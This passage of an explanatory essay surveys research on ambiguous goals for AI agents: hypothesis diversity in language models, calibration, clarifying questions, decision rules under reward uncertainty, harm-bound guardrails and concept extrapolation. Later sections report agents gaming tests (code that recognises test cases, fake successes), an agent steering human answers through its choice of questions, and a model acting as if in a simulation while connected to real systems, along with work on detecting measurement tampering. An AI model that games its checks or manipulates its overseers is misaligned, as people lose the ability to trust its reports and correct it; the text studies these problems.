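A short list helps only if it includes the intended reading. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on problems small enough for a computer to list every valid answer. The models had to propose causal graphs that explain how a system responds to interventions, stacks of blocks that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a few observations. The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were valid answers. The table shows the share of valid answers that each model found.

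| Problem | Valid answers | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks of blocks, smaller | 27 | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| Stacks of blocks, larger | 125 | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Causal graphs | 160 | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Logical formulas, hardest version | varies | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

On the causal graphs and the larger set of stacks, every proposal was valid, so the models missed answers only because they repeated themselves. Drawing 160 times at random, with replacement, from a complete list of 160 answers would find about 63% of them. The models did roughly as well without such a list.

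Chen and colleagues explain why more samples may not help. If K favourite hypotheses have a combined probability of α, then N independent samples contain on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different hypotheses. Suppose ten favourites account for 99% of the probability. A hundred samples would then include at most 11 different hypotheses, and a thousand at most 20. On the hardest formulas, tripling the number of samples raised the share that Claude Opus 4 found by 1.8 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 9.9. Making the output more random did not reliably help either.

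The models also tended to give simple answers. In one test, none of seven models found a valid formula with more than three operators. When the prompt specified how complex each formula should be, four of them found some, and Grok-4 found 17.2%. However, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then found fewer valid formulas overall. A model's list of possible readings could therefore omit the intended one if it is more complicated than the others, just as image classifiers can miss the vehicle beside a simple digit.

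A proposed rule can also fit every example and fail later. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples of how to transform a coloured grid and ten new grids to solve. They checked by hand that the examples made each rule clear. The best open-weight model they tested solved 63% of the grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some errors may be slips in applying the right rule, while others could come from rules that match the intended one on most grids and differ on the rest.

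Good tests would expose such rules, but language models often choose tests that can't. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule and let them test other triples. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might test 8-10-12 and hear "yes", but that triple also fits the hidden rule, "any increasing numbers". Testing 1-2-9, which fits only the hidden rule, would distinguish the two.

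In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similar task with up to 45 tests. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-32B, in its reasoning mode, proposed a triple that contradicted its current guess in only about one of eight tests. Asking models to consider opposites, or to track a rule and its complement together, raised the average success rate of the reasoning models from 42% to 56%. This suggests that keeping a rival hypothesis in mind improves the search, even without calculating probabilities.

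### Do models weigh the evidence well?

Once a model has several readings, it has to update their probabilities correctly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with published biology results. A model reads a hypothesis, such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this type of cell", and up to 16 related findings. It then states the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

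Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. But the probabilities they stated were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%. They also changed their estimates more than each new finding justified. Training a smaller open model to give accurate probabilities largely corrected this, which shows that the weakness isn't inherent in language models.

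Even the trained model needed a separate calculation to choose experiments well. When Igoe and colleagues asked models directly which result to look at first, the best choices reduced uncertainty by 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. Using the trained model's probabilities to calculate the expected information from each experiment raised this to 0.155 bits, while prompting the trained model directly gave no such gain. This supports using the language model to propose hypotheses and a separate procedure to weigh them.

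A stated probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A learner that has seen seven successes in ten trials and one that has seen 700 in 1,000 can both predict a 70% chance of success, but ten new failures should change the first prediction much more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on such cases and found that equal predictions could change by very different amounts after new evidence. When a model was simply told a rate, one way of asking led it to keep that rate whatever evidence followed, while another with the same correct answer led it to give the rate the weight of 54 observations. Larger models were no closer to the correct weight than smaller ones.

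An agent can also fail to keep hypotheses separate in its memory. *LAMB* (2026) gives the example of a mug that is either in the cabinet or in the sink. If an agent stores only a separate 50% chance for each place, it gives a 25% chance to the mug being in both places at once, which is the same mistake the household robot made with "tidy" and "safe". LAMB avoids this by storing each complete hypothesis as a separate internal state, with eight states in the reported setup. But these states are not written in words, so people can't read the alternatives directly.

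Another risk is that reasoning in words can commit a language model to its first guess. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised chain of reasoning in which every later step depends on that guess, so the model is unlikely to write anything that contradicts it.

In one real case, models had only two readings to consider. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes tests in which models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. Claude Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to be real. For a research model that had stopped to investigate the question, the figures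 were 31% and 66%. So the models could recognise the evidence, but the context of the run biased how they interpreted it. Mentioning the alternative was also not enough to change what Mythos 5 did. At one point, stronger evidence raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not change significantly. Anthropic first concluded that the models believed they were in a simulation, but later judged that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote.

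### Do agents ask which reading a person meant?

An agent that can't settle an ambiguity can ask about it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) prompted a language model to ask open-ended questions or invent examples for the user to judge, including some the user might not have considered. This could bring up cases like the cheerful robot.

Agents often don't ask about missing information unless someone makes them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three agents incomplete workplace tasks and a tool for questioning the user. Out of 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43% of the way through the task for GPT-5.2 and halfway through for Claude. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one study in which ten language models asked too few questions, especially later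 in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking.

Asking users more questions doesn't necessarily help. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web tasks. Simulated users rephrased each task and sometimes left out requirements. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rephrased ones. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, but only 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its score on the rephrased tasks (43.4% without the requirement, 42.1% with it).

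Better questions would have recovered only part of the loss. In 17% of the runs that scored below the original, the agent lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, it attempted what the user had asked for but got something wrong.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose online checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The user wants each order charged once, but most of the timed-out payments went through, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice. The agent has to read the logs to find out that the request conflicts with the user's goal.

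On 64 tasks of this kind, eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full specification. Telling models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted raised their scores by 16 to 34 points over following it literally, but they still scored lower than with the full specification. Most failures happened because the models used the available evidence poorly, for example by never opening the record that would have settled the question.

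Training can improve the clarifying questions a model asks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model both for asking when a request is ambiguous and for how much information the answer adds. With only the information reward, the model asked useful questions too rarely. It asked more often with only the ambiguity reward, but the questions were less useful. The paper tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and a simulated user who always cooperated. It did not test larger models or less helpful users.

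### What might never be proposed

Repeated proposals are a problem even when there is no complete list to compare them with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found the evidence weaker than it had appeared. The original work compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, but two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. Some similarity remained after the researchers accounted for this, and changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. HypoSpace avoids having to choose a comparison because it counts repeats against a complete list.

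Combining several language models adds fewer alternatives than you would expect from their number, because models from different companies often make the same errors. They can also share biases about evidence. When the models that Igoe and colleagues tested disagreed with experts about which findings were most relevant, the models differed from the experts in the same direction.

Some distinctions are hard to put into words. Piriyakulkij and colleagues assume that people can define each hypothesis in clear English, and they point out that even "chair" is hard to define. Code can express some distinctions that are awkward in words, such as the exact shape of a handwritten character, but the language model still has to propose them. Their method is also limited to concepts the pretrained model has already learned. If the model assigns the intended reading zero probability, drawing more samples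 won't produce it.

Diversity objectives, by contrast, can only find distinctions that show up in the data. Two heads can separate photographs by a pattern of sensor noise that nobody has named, but they can't reveal an ambiguity about cheerful robots if no photograph shows one. An engineer could combine the approaches by training heads to find splits in the data, then asking a language model to describe those splits and suggest cases that the data omit. The descriptions would still need testing, because a plausible name such as "background" may fit most of the examples on which two heads disagree without being what separates them.

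## Can an agent act well while many hypotheses remain?

An agent often has to act while its goal is still ambiguous, so it needs a rule for choosing an action given several possible rewards. The cautious CoinRun agent averaged its two candidate rewards and got the coin more often than a standard agent. But "reach the end" and "get the coin" barely conflict, because an agent can usually do both. The choice of rule matters more when pursuing one possible goal means neglecting another.

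### Five rules that choose differently

Suppose Armstrong's survey agent has two equally likely hypotheses: happy clicks earn the reward, or smiles do. It has five options for treating the next group of customers. The table shows how many clicks and smiles each option would produce and how five rules score the results. Bold marks each rule's choice.

| Action | Clicks | Smiles | Average | Sum of logs | Smooth minimum (k = 0.1) | Worst case | Largest regret |
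|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the survey | 20 | 1 | **10.5** | 3.00 | 6.5 | 1 | 11 |
| Help, then push the survey | 13 | 5 | 9.0 | 4.17 | 8.2 | 5 | **7** |
| Help, then mention the survey | 10 | 7 | 8.5 | **4.25** | **8.4** | 7 | 10 |
| Help and chat | 8 | 8 | 8.0 | 4.16 | 8.0 | **8** | 12 |
| Tell jokes | 0 | 12 | 6.0 | −∞ | 4.3 | 0 | 20 |

The average lets a large gain under one hypothesis make up for a poor result under the other, so it favours pushing the survey.

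With the sum of logarithms, going from 1 smile to 2 counts as much as going from 10 clicks to 20. This favours actions that do fairly well on both. A reward of zero under either hypothesis rules an action out, and the rule doesn't work with negative rewards. Armstrong suggests this rule for his agent trained on videos of happy people, which would produce a lot of videos, but also a lot of happy people.

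The smooth minimum is −(1/k) · log(average of e^(−k · reward)). As k increases, it moves from near the average reward to near the worst case. In this example, raising k from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.1 and then 1 moves the choice down the table one row at a time, from "push the survey" to "help and chat". Armstrong proposes starting with a very cautious rule like this one, because neglecting one part of what people value could ruin the result. The agent could adopt a better-fitting rule as it learned more about people's preferences.

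The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the action whose lowest reward is highest. Minimax regret instead picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an action's reward falls short of the best one available under the same hypothesis. Pushing the survey gets 1 smile when jokes would have got 12, so its largest regret is 11.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that maximin is too conservative because it ignores whether another policy could have done better. Suppose a third hypothesis gives all five actions a reward of zero. Every action then has a worst case of zero, so maximin cannot choose between them, but their regrets stay the same. A drawback of regret is that it depends on actions the agent rejects. If the agent could not tell jokes, the most smiles available would be 8, and pushing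 the survey would tie for the lowest regret.

### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying a hypothesis's reward function by ten, or adding ten to every reward, doesn't change which action is best under that hypothesis. But it can change which action a rule chooses when it combines that hypothesis with others. The table shows what each rule chooses after such a change to the smile rewards.

| Rule | Original | Smile rewards × 10 | Smile rewards + 10 |
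|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Push the survey | Tell jokes | Push the survey |
| Sum of logs | Help, then mention | Help, then mention | Push the survey |
| Smooth minimum | Help, then mention | Help, then push | Push the survey |
| Worst case | Help and chat | Help, then push | Help, then push |
| Minimax regret | Help, then push | Tell jokes | Help, then push |

Multiplication doesn't affect the sum of logs, and addition doesn't affect the average or minimax regret. Every rule is affected by at least one of the two operations.

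An engineer could put all the hypotheses on a common scale, for example by scoring a default action as 0 and the best available action as 1. But that scale depends on what the agent can do. If the agent discovered a way to produce 1,000 smiles at once, each smile would count for far less, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

### Measuring the cost of ambiguity

Armstrong measures reward splintering as Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r), which is how much an agent loses by having to serve several hypotheses at once. He weights each hypothesis r by f(r) = exp(−d − c), where d is how far r departs from the training rewards and c is its complexity.

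In the survey example, rescaling the weights to add up to 1 gives each hypothesis a weight of one half. The best action for clicks earns 20 and the best for smiles earns 12, so the first term is 16. The best action for the mixture earns 10.5, so the measure is 16 − 10.5 = 5.5.

This is also the average regret of pushing the survey, since the regret is 0 under "clicks" and 11 under "smiles". In general, the measure is the smallest average regret that any policy can achieve, because a policy's reward under a weighted mixture is the weighted sum of its rewards under each hypothesis. Armstrong suggests that when the measure passes some threshold, the agent should treat its reward as splintered and act cautiously or ask for help.

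However, an average can hide a rare disaster, because a hypothesis with a weight of 1% and a regret of 550 also contributes 5.5. Duplicate hypotheses also distort the measure. If the agent lists "clicks" twice under slightly different descriptions, the weight of "smiles" drops to one third and the measure falls to 3.7. With ten versions of "clicks", the measure falls to 1, although the real conflict is the same. The measure also depends on the scale of each reward, so a fixed threshold means little until the hypotheses share a scale.

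### How extra hypotheses can leave nothing to do

Suppose an agent rejects any action that looks unacceptable under at least one hypothesis, and each hypothesis independently forbids a tenth of the actions. The share that remains after n hypotheses is 0.9^n:

| Hypotheses | Share of actions left | Expected number left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 900 |
| 5 | 59% | 590 |
| 20 | 12% | 122 |
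| 100 | 0.003% | 0.03 |

With 100 hypotheses, there is a 97% chance that none of the 1,000 actions is left.

The number of actions left to the agent depends heavily on how much the hypotheses overlap in what they rule out. If each hypothesis rules out the same tenth of the actions, 90% remain however many hypotheses there are, but ten hypotheses that each rule out a different tenth leave none. Sensible readings of a goal probably overlap a lot. For example, disabling a smoke alarm is bad under most readings of "safe". There is no reason to expect the same overlap among trivial hypotheses, so they can rule out the agent's options much faster.

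Minimax regret has a similar problem. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that adding a possible environment can never lower the worst-case regret of the best single policy. The same is true of adding a possible reward.

There are several ways to limit the damage.

An agent that **weights hypotheses by probability** doesn't reject an action just because it would be bad under one unlikely hypothesis. A small chance of a very large loss can still affect the agent's choice, as long as the scale of the rewards reflects how bad the loss would be. AssistanceZero could act with 10^400 possible goals because it maximised expected reward and did not require an action to be acceptable under every goal.

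**Dropping near-duplicate hypotheses** corrects the weights, which improves the average, the sum of logs and Armstrong's measure. But it does little to prevent paralysis, because a copy rules out the same actions as the original, so worst-case rules give the same answer with or without the copy.

**A safe default**, such as stopping or handing control to a person, gives the agent an option when it has rejected every other action. The default has to be acceptable in the current situation. Stopping may not be safe for a kitchen robot holding a pan of hot oil.

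**Asking when the answer affects the decision** can remove the conflict with few questions. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random decision problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The agent asked questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 5?", and each answer halved the range of possible values for that reward. It asked about rewards that had wide ranges and that it would collect often under either its current policy or the policy it might regret not following. On average it found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions, even though 68% of the original uncertainty remained. Always asking about the widest range left only 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

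In a larger problem about allocating servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The questions covered only 12% of the combinations, compared with 68% when the agent used maximin. The simulated users always answered correctly, and the agent already knew what its actions would do. Real users make mistakes and may be unable to answer some questions.

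If the agent will learn the answer just before it acts, it can also prepare several policies and choose between them then. Across a range of test problems, Lutz and colleagues found that adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, often to near zero. In the survey example, preparing both "push the survey" and "tell jokes" would reduce the largest regret from 7 to 0.

### How hard is it to find the best policy?

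The survey agent chooses from five actions, but an agent that acts over many steps has to search a huge number of policies. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that finding the policy with minimax regret is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. Researchers widely believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible reward functions. If the agent has a short, explicit list of them, knows how its actions affect the world, and may choose actions at random, it can calculate the best achievable value for each reward function. It can then find the minimax-regret policy by solving one linear program, which computers can do efficiently. But if it knows only an upper and lower bound for each of 50 rewards, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, ways to set every reward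 to one of its bounds.

Regan and Boutilier start with a few of these combinations and keep adding the one under which the current policy has the most regret. This usually takes few rounds, but each search for the next combination is slow. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, list every policy that would be optimal under some possible reward. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the number of such policies, which can be very large.

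The problem can be hard even with a short list if the agent is not allowed to randomise. Lutz and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a set of environments. Each environment stands for one condition, such as "x is true or y is false", and the agent's policy assigns true or false to every variable. A policy has zero regret in all the environments exactly when its assignment satisfies every condition, and finding such an assignment is NP-hard. These environments differ in what actions do, so the proof does not directly cover a list in which only the rewards differ.

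Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) found a similar contrast for worst-case reward. In a model that limits how many states can differ from their expected values, earlier work had shown that randomised policies are easy to compute if only the rewards are uncertain. Wu and colleagues showed that deterministic policies are NP-hard to compute even if only one final reward can change.

Minimax regret is easier to compute when the uncertainties in different states are independent, and *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) solves for it step by step in that case. But ambiguity about a goal is usually not independent across states. If people meant smiles, then smiles count in every state, and a method that lets the answer change from state to state guards against combinations that could never occur.

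### Pessimistic agents with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, combines worst-case reasoning with a fallback. Their agent takes its most probable world models, which together cover a share β of its beliefs, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across them.

At each step the agent may let a mentor act instead. It samples one plausible world model and one plausible model of the mentor, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if that estimate exceeds the worst-case estimate of its own reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case estimate is zero for every action.

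Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring at any step goes to zero. The agent can also do better. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. The chance that the agent never causes such an event for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

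1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world model. The proof also uses an alternative model that is identical to the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and c is the alternative's prior probability relative to the true model's. No evidence from before the event can favour either model, so if β is high enough, the alternative stays in the agent's set and the agent avoids the event or defers.

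A strange hypothesis that nobody believes therefore keeps the agent safe, and the agent's designers never have to describe the catastrophe. But the agent must be extremely cautious for this to work. If w and c are both one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.999999%.

The theorem assumes that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both in the agent's model classes, and that the true rewards stay above some positive minimum. A program within the agent's computing limits must be able to recognise the event from the history, although nobody has to write that program. The mentor has to be safe, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the mentor does. For rich model classes, the agent requires far too much computation to run, and the performance results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter cite an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism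 did more harm than good.

### Bounding the chance of harm

Another approach lets the agent choose its goals and adds a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions. If one of several theories is true but nobody knows which, the highest estimate of harm under any of them is a safe upper bound. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on harm bounds, apply this to the theories that pass a probability threshold α.

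Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1% under the first, 1% under the second and 50% under the third. The weighted average is 5.4%. With α = 0.05 all three theories stay, and the bound is 50%. With α = 0.2 the third theory is dropped, because it has only 10% of the combined probability of the theories ranked at or above it, and the bound falls to 1%. A guardrail that blocks actions when the bound is above 2% would stop this action with α = 0.05 but allow it with α = 0.2.

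If α is low enough, the true theory very probably stays in the set, and as long as it does, the bound is never too low for any action. This guarantee holds even if the data change over time. When observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule. It takes the estimate of the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which here is the third (10% × 50%). This bound eventually holds too, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of data required.

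Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a game with ten actions and a hidden rule for their rewards. The agent tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 0, where the guarantee applies, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

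A limit on the risk of each action also lets risk build up over many actions. Even with access to the true rule, a guardrail that allowed a 10% chance of harm per action let many agents die. If every action carried that risk, 93% of agents would die within the game's 25 steps. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

The 2026 update, by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero and other institutions, uses a single predictor that averages over explanations. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer when the increase is too large. Harm that would happen anyway therefore doesn't count against the answer. The predictor's uncertainty must also include uncertainty about what a statement means, so that it doesn't confidently adopt one reading.

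The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that systematically hides danger. Among randomly initialised predictors with the same training loss, let R be the largest share that is dangerous, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C · R. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a thousand.

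Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They do not measure either number for a real system. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

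### What if the truth is missing, or the set is full of trivial alternatives?

The guarantees for minimax regret, pessimistic agents and the 2024 harm bounds all assume that the truth is in the set of hypotheses. Suppose the survey agent's customers mainly wanted their problems solved, and chatting left too little time for that. The worst-case rule guaranteed a value of at least 8, but that guarantee covered only clicks and smiles, so "help and chat" might be worth only 3.

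More data may not help if the true theory is missing from the agent's set. An agent that learns from independent observations comes to favour the available theories that best predict them, but those theories may still be wrong about harm that the observations do not reveal. A harm bound can still hold if some remaining theory is at least as pessimistic about the action as the true theory, but the theorems do not guarantee that there is such a theory.

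Cohen and Hutter's theorems assume that one of the agent's world models is right. This assumption is almost harmless if the agent considers every world model that a computer could approximate, but nobody can run such an agent. A practical agent might have two trained heads or 20 proposals from a language model, and the theorems apply to it only if one of those is right.

Adding every hypothesis that fits the data creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent has 1,000 untried actions, and for each one there is a hypothesis that it causes a catastrophe. No past observation contradicts these hypotheses. If they all stay in the set, every action has the same worst case and the same large regret, so the agent can't use either worst-case rule to choose between them. The harm bound is also 100% for every action. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem, because some simple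 theories may predict harm from harmless actions however much data the agent collects.

Averaging over the hypotheses works better. If the odd hypotheses each have a probability of one in a million, they add the same tiny expected loss to every action and leave the ranking of actions unchanged. A probability threshold would remove these hypotheses, but it would also remove the true one if that started out just as improbable. The agent then can't tell a baseless warning from a correct one by probability alone, and needs a mentor, a safe default or an answer from someone who knows.

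## What happens when the agent's world model holds concepts that people lack?

An agent that is unsure about its goal can ask someone who knows the answer, but as its world model grows, there may be no such person. The discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay on whether software could find human concepts inside a predictive model, includes the example of robotic surgery that turns a dog into its own mirror image. Every organ is healthy, but the molecules of living things have a left- or right-handed form, so the mirrored dog can't live on any food on Earth and starves. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would have approved a plan that left the dog "healthy", without knowing there was anything to ask about.

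### New features split old concepts and sometimes reunite them

A richer world model contains more features that could explain the same labels, as when the survey agent began to notice smiles, but not all of them produce a split worth tracking. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes images that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the images contain hundreds, because a single curve of either zero is enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. If the agent later sees a zero above a one, the useful split is between top and bottom, but other splits are useful if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match.

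The labelled data therefore allow hundreds of splits, and the agent's other experience determines which ones matter. This keeps the list of relevant splits short, but it also makes the list depend on what the agent can observe or predict, and a capable agent can predict situations that people have never imagined.

A concept that splits may have one natural successor or several. Armstrong thinks that physicists usually found only one sensible way to carry a concept into a new theory. But "temperature" has at least two successors, a physical quantity that relates energy to entropy and the feeling of hot or cold. An engineer designing an engine needs the first, while one designing a coat needs both.

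Where to draw a concept's boundary matters more in a goal than in a description. Armstrong gives the example of people with amnesia who can't form new memories. If a psychologist decides that these people have something other than "true happiness", only the terminology changes, but an agent whose goal is happiness and who makes the same decision no longer counts their happiness and may sacrifice it for something else.

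Armstrong suggests settling such cases by asking why people value the concept. For example, people value happiness as an inner state, so if smiles and feelings don't match, the agent should go by the feelings. If that isn't enough, the agent can use people's broader preferences about how to extend their values, such as consistency and respect for individuals. Sometimes even these preferences will support different answers depending on how someone presents the problem. The agent should then act on a cautious mixture of the candidates and accept that there is nothing more to learn.

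New features can also bring diverged goals back together, which Armstrong calls *reconvergence*, as in the earlier case where the programmers' approval covered both making people happy and enforcing the law. But approval is itself ambiguous, because "what the programmers approve of" and "what they would approve of if they understood it" match in training and diverge once the agent can do things that the programmers don't understand.

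### Questions that people cannot answer

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised a practical objection in reply to Armstrong. He was cautiously optimistic that an agent could generate several hypotheses and detect when they conflict, but much less sure what should happen next. An image classifier can display two pictures and let a person choose. Two abstract concepts, each an enormously complicated pattern in the agent's world model, cannot be shown as pictures, and Byrnes did not know how anyone would write code to turn a conflict between them into a question.

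The agent could do the translating. Byrnes considers an agent that wants to find out what the person really wants and uses its own intelligence to work out how to ask. But asking then depends on the agent's motivation, so asking no longer protects people if that part of the motivation is wrong.

Consequences are often easier to explain than concepts. The dog's owner can answer "Do you want a dog that can't eat?" without understanding molecular handedness. Many conflicts between unfamiliar concepts probably have familiar consequences too. Explaining the consequences may be harder in the extreme case given in *Concept Extrapolation*, an introduction to a series of posts on the subject, where an agent has to define "human beings" in terms of quantum fields. Any major plan also has far more consequences than a person can read about, so someone has to choose which ones to mention, and if the agent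 chooses, it can influence the person's answer.

### When the agent can steer the answers

Armstrong explains how asking people could fail even if they understand every question. Suppose the survey agent can ask "Should customers leave happy?" or "Should we respect what customers report?" It would treat a "yes" to the first as evidence for smiles and a "yes" to the second as evidence for clicks. If it can predict that people will say "yes" to both, it chooses its own reward by choosing which question to ask.

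The agent may also have a reason to prefer one answer. In the earlier example, it could produce at most 20 clicks or 12 smiles per group of customers. An agent that wants a high score on whichever measure it ends up with would ask the question that leads people to choose clicks.

Armstrong's remedy is to give the agent a set of questions and answers, some labelled as manipulative, and have it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. The agent could refine this standard by asking people to label sample questions it proposes. But these requests for labels are questions too, so they also have to be honest.

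Armstrong expects this to work only up to a point. A sufficiently capable agent could get any answer it wanted from people by asking only questions that count as honest under the standard it has learned. It could also control what people would add to that standard. People could then teach it nothing, because it would know that it could have led them to teach it the opposite. It would have to use its own judgement to extend its goal and its idea of manipulation. Armstrong would add extra caution at that stage, because an agent that models human caution will probably underestimate how much it needs.

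The argument is strongest when the agent writes the questions people answer and their answers depend on the wording. If a person gives the same answer to every fair version of a question, the agent can predict the answer but can't change it by rewording the question. Developers could therefore have someone other than the agent ask each question in several ways, and keep both hypotheses if the answers differ. That would not stop an agent from influencing people's opinions by other means, such as controlling what they see.

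### Real success and measured success

People will still need to know whether an agent achieved a result or only made the measurements look good, however unfamiliar its concepts become. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AIs already do things like write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying this split. Each has a *trusted set*, in which every measurement matches the truth, and an *untrusted set*, in which some measurements may be wrong and nobody knows which. The trusted set represents the early part of training, when people still understand what the agent is doing. The task is to separate real successes from fake ones when all the measurements are positive, without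 any labelled examples of fakes.

One example of a fake success is a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first. It passes tests that check that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

| Dataset | Real success | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after a "robber" and a "protector" have run their code | The vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description |
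| Stories | An AI in a story makes its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions |
| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Signs of each edit in the final text |
| Functions | A program is correct | Its test results |

Roger and colleagues started from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them to predict the measurements. To predict what the sensors will show, a model may first have to determine whether the diamond is there. If so, its activations contain the answer. The difficulty is finding it without confusing it with "all the sensors look good", which the activations also contain.

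The most successful method used cases where the measurements contradict each other. For example, if the vault is as shiny as a diamond but its description doesn't mention one, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. They assumed that successful tampering leaves traces in the activations similar to those of tampering that partly failed.

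A second method trained a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes would look stranger than real successes. A third removed the direction in the activations that represents "all measurements positive", then used the trusted data to train a probe on what remained of the activations. A fourth left some of the untrusted examples out of part of the training that taught the model to predict the measurements.

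The researchers trained classifiers on the true labels to set a ceiling on performance. On the vault data, all four methods beat simple baselines, but the paper calls them close to the ceiling in one place and far from it in another. On the stories, the method based on contradictions did best but remained well below a nearly perfect ceiling. Some probes trained only on trusted stories had learned a feature that led them to rate fake successes above real ones. On text properties, the contradiction method again beat the baselines but did not come close to the ceiling. On functions, no method clearly improved on the baselines.

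Roger and colleagues point out that the last two datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt at tampering leaves strong evidence behind, so the poor results may reflect the data rather than the methods. A capable agent that rarely fails would also leave few contradictions to learn from. ACE, which researchers later tested on the vault and story data, depends less on such failures. All four datasets were fixed in advance, with no agent trying to evade the detector.

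The approach also requires people to have the concept they want to measure. They can install several meters to check whether a power plant generates electricity, but they can't do the same for a property that only the agent understands.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

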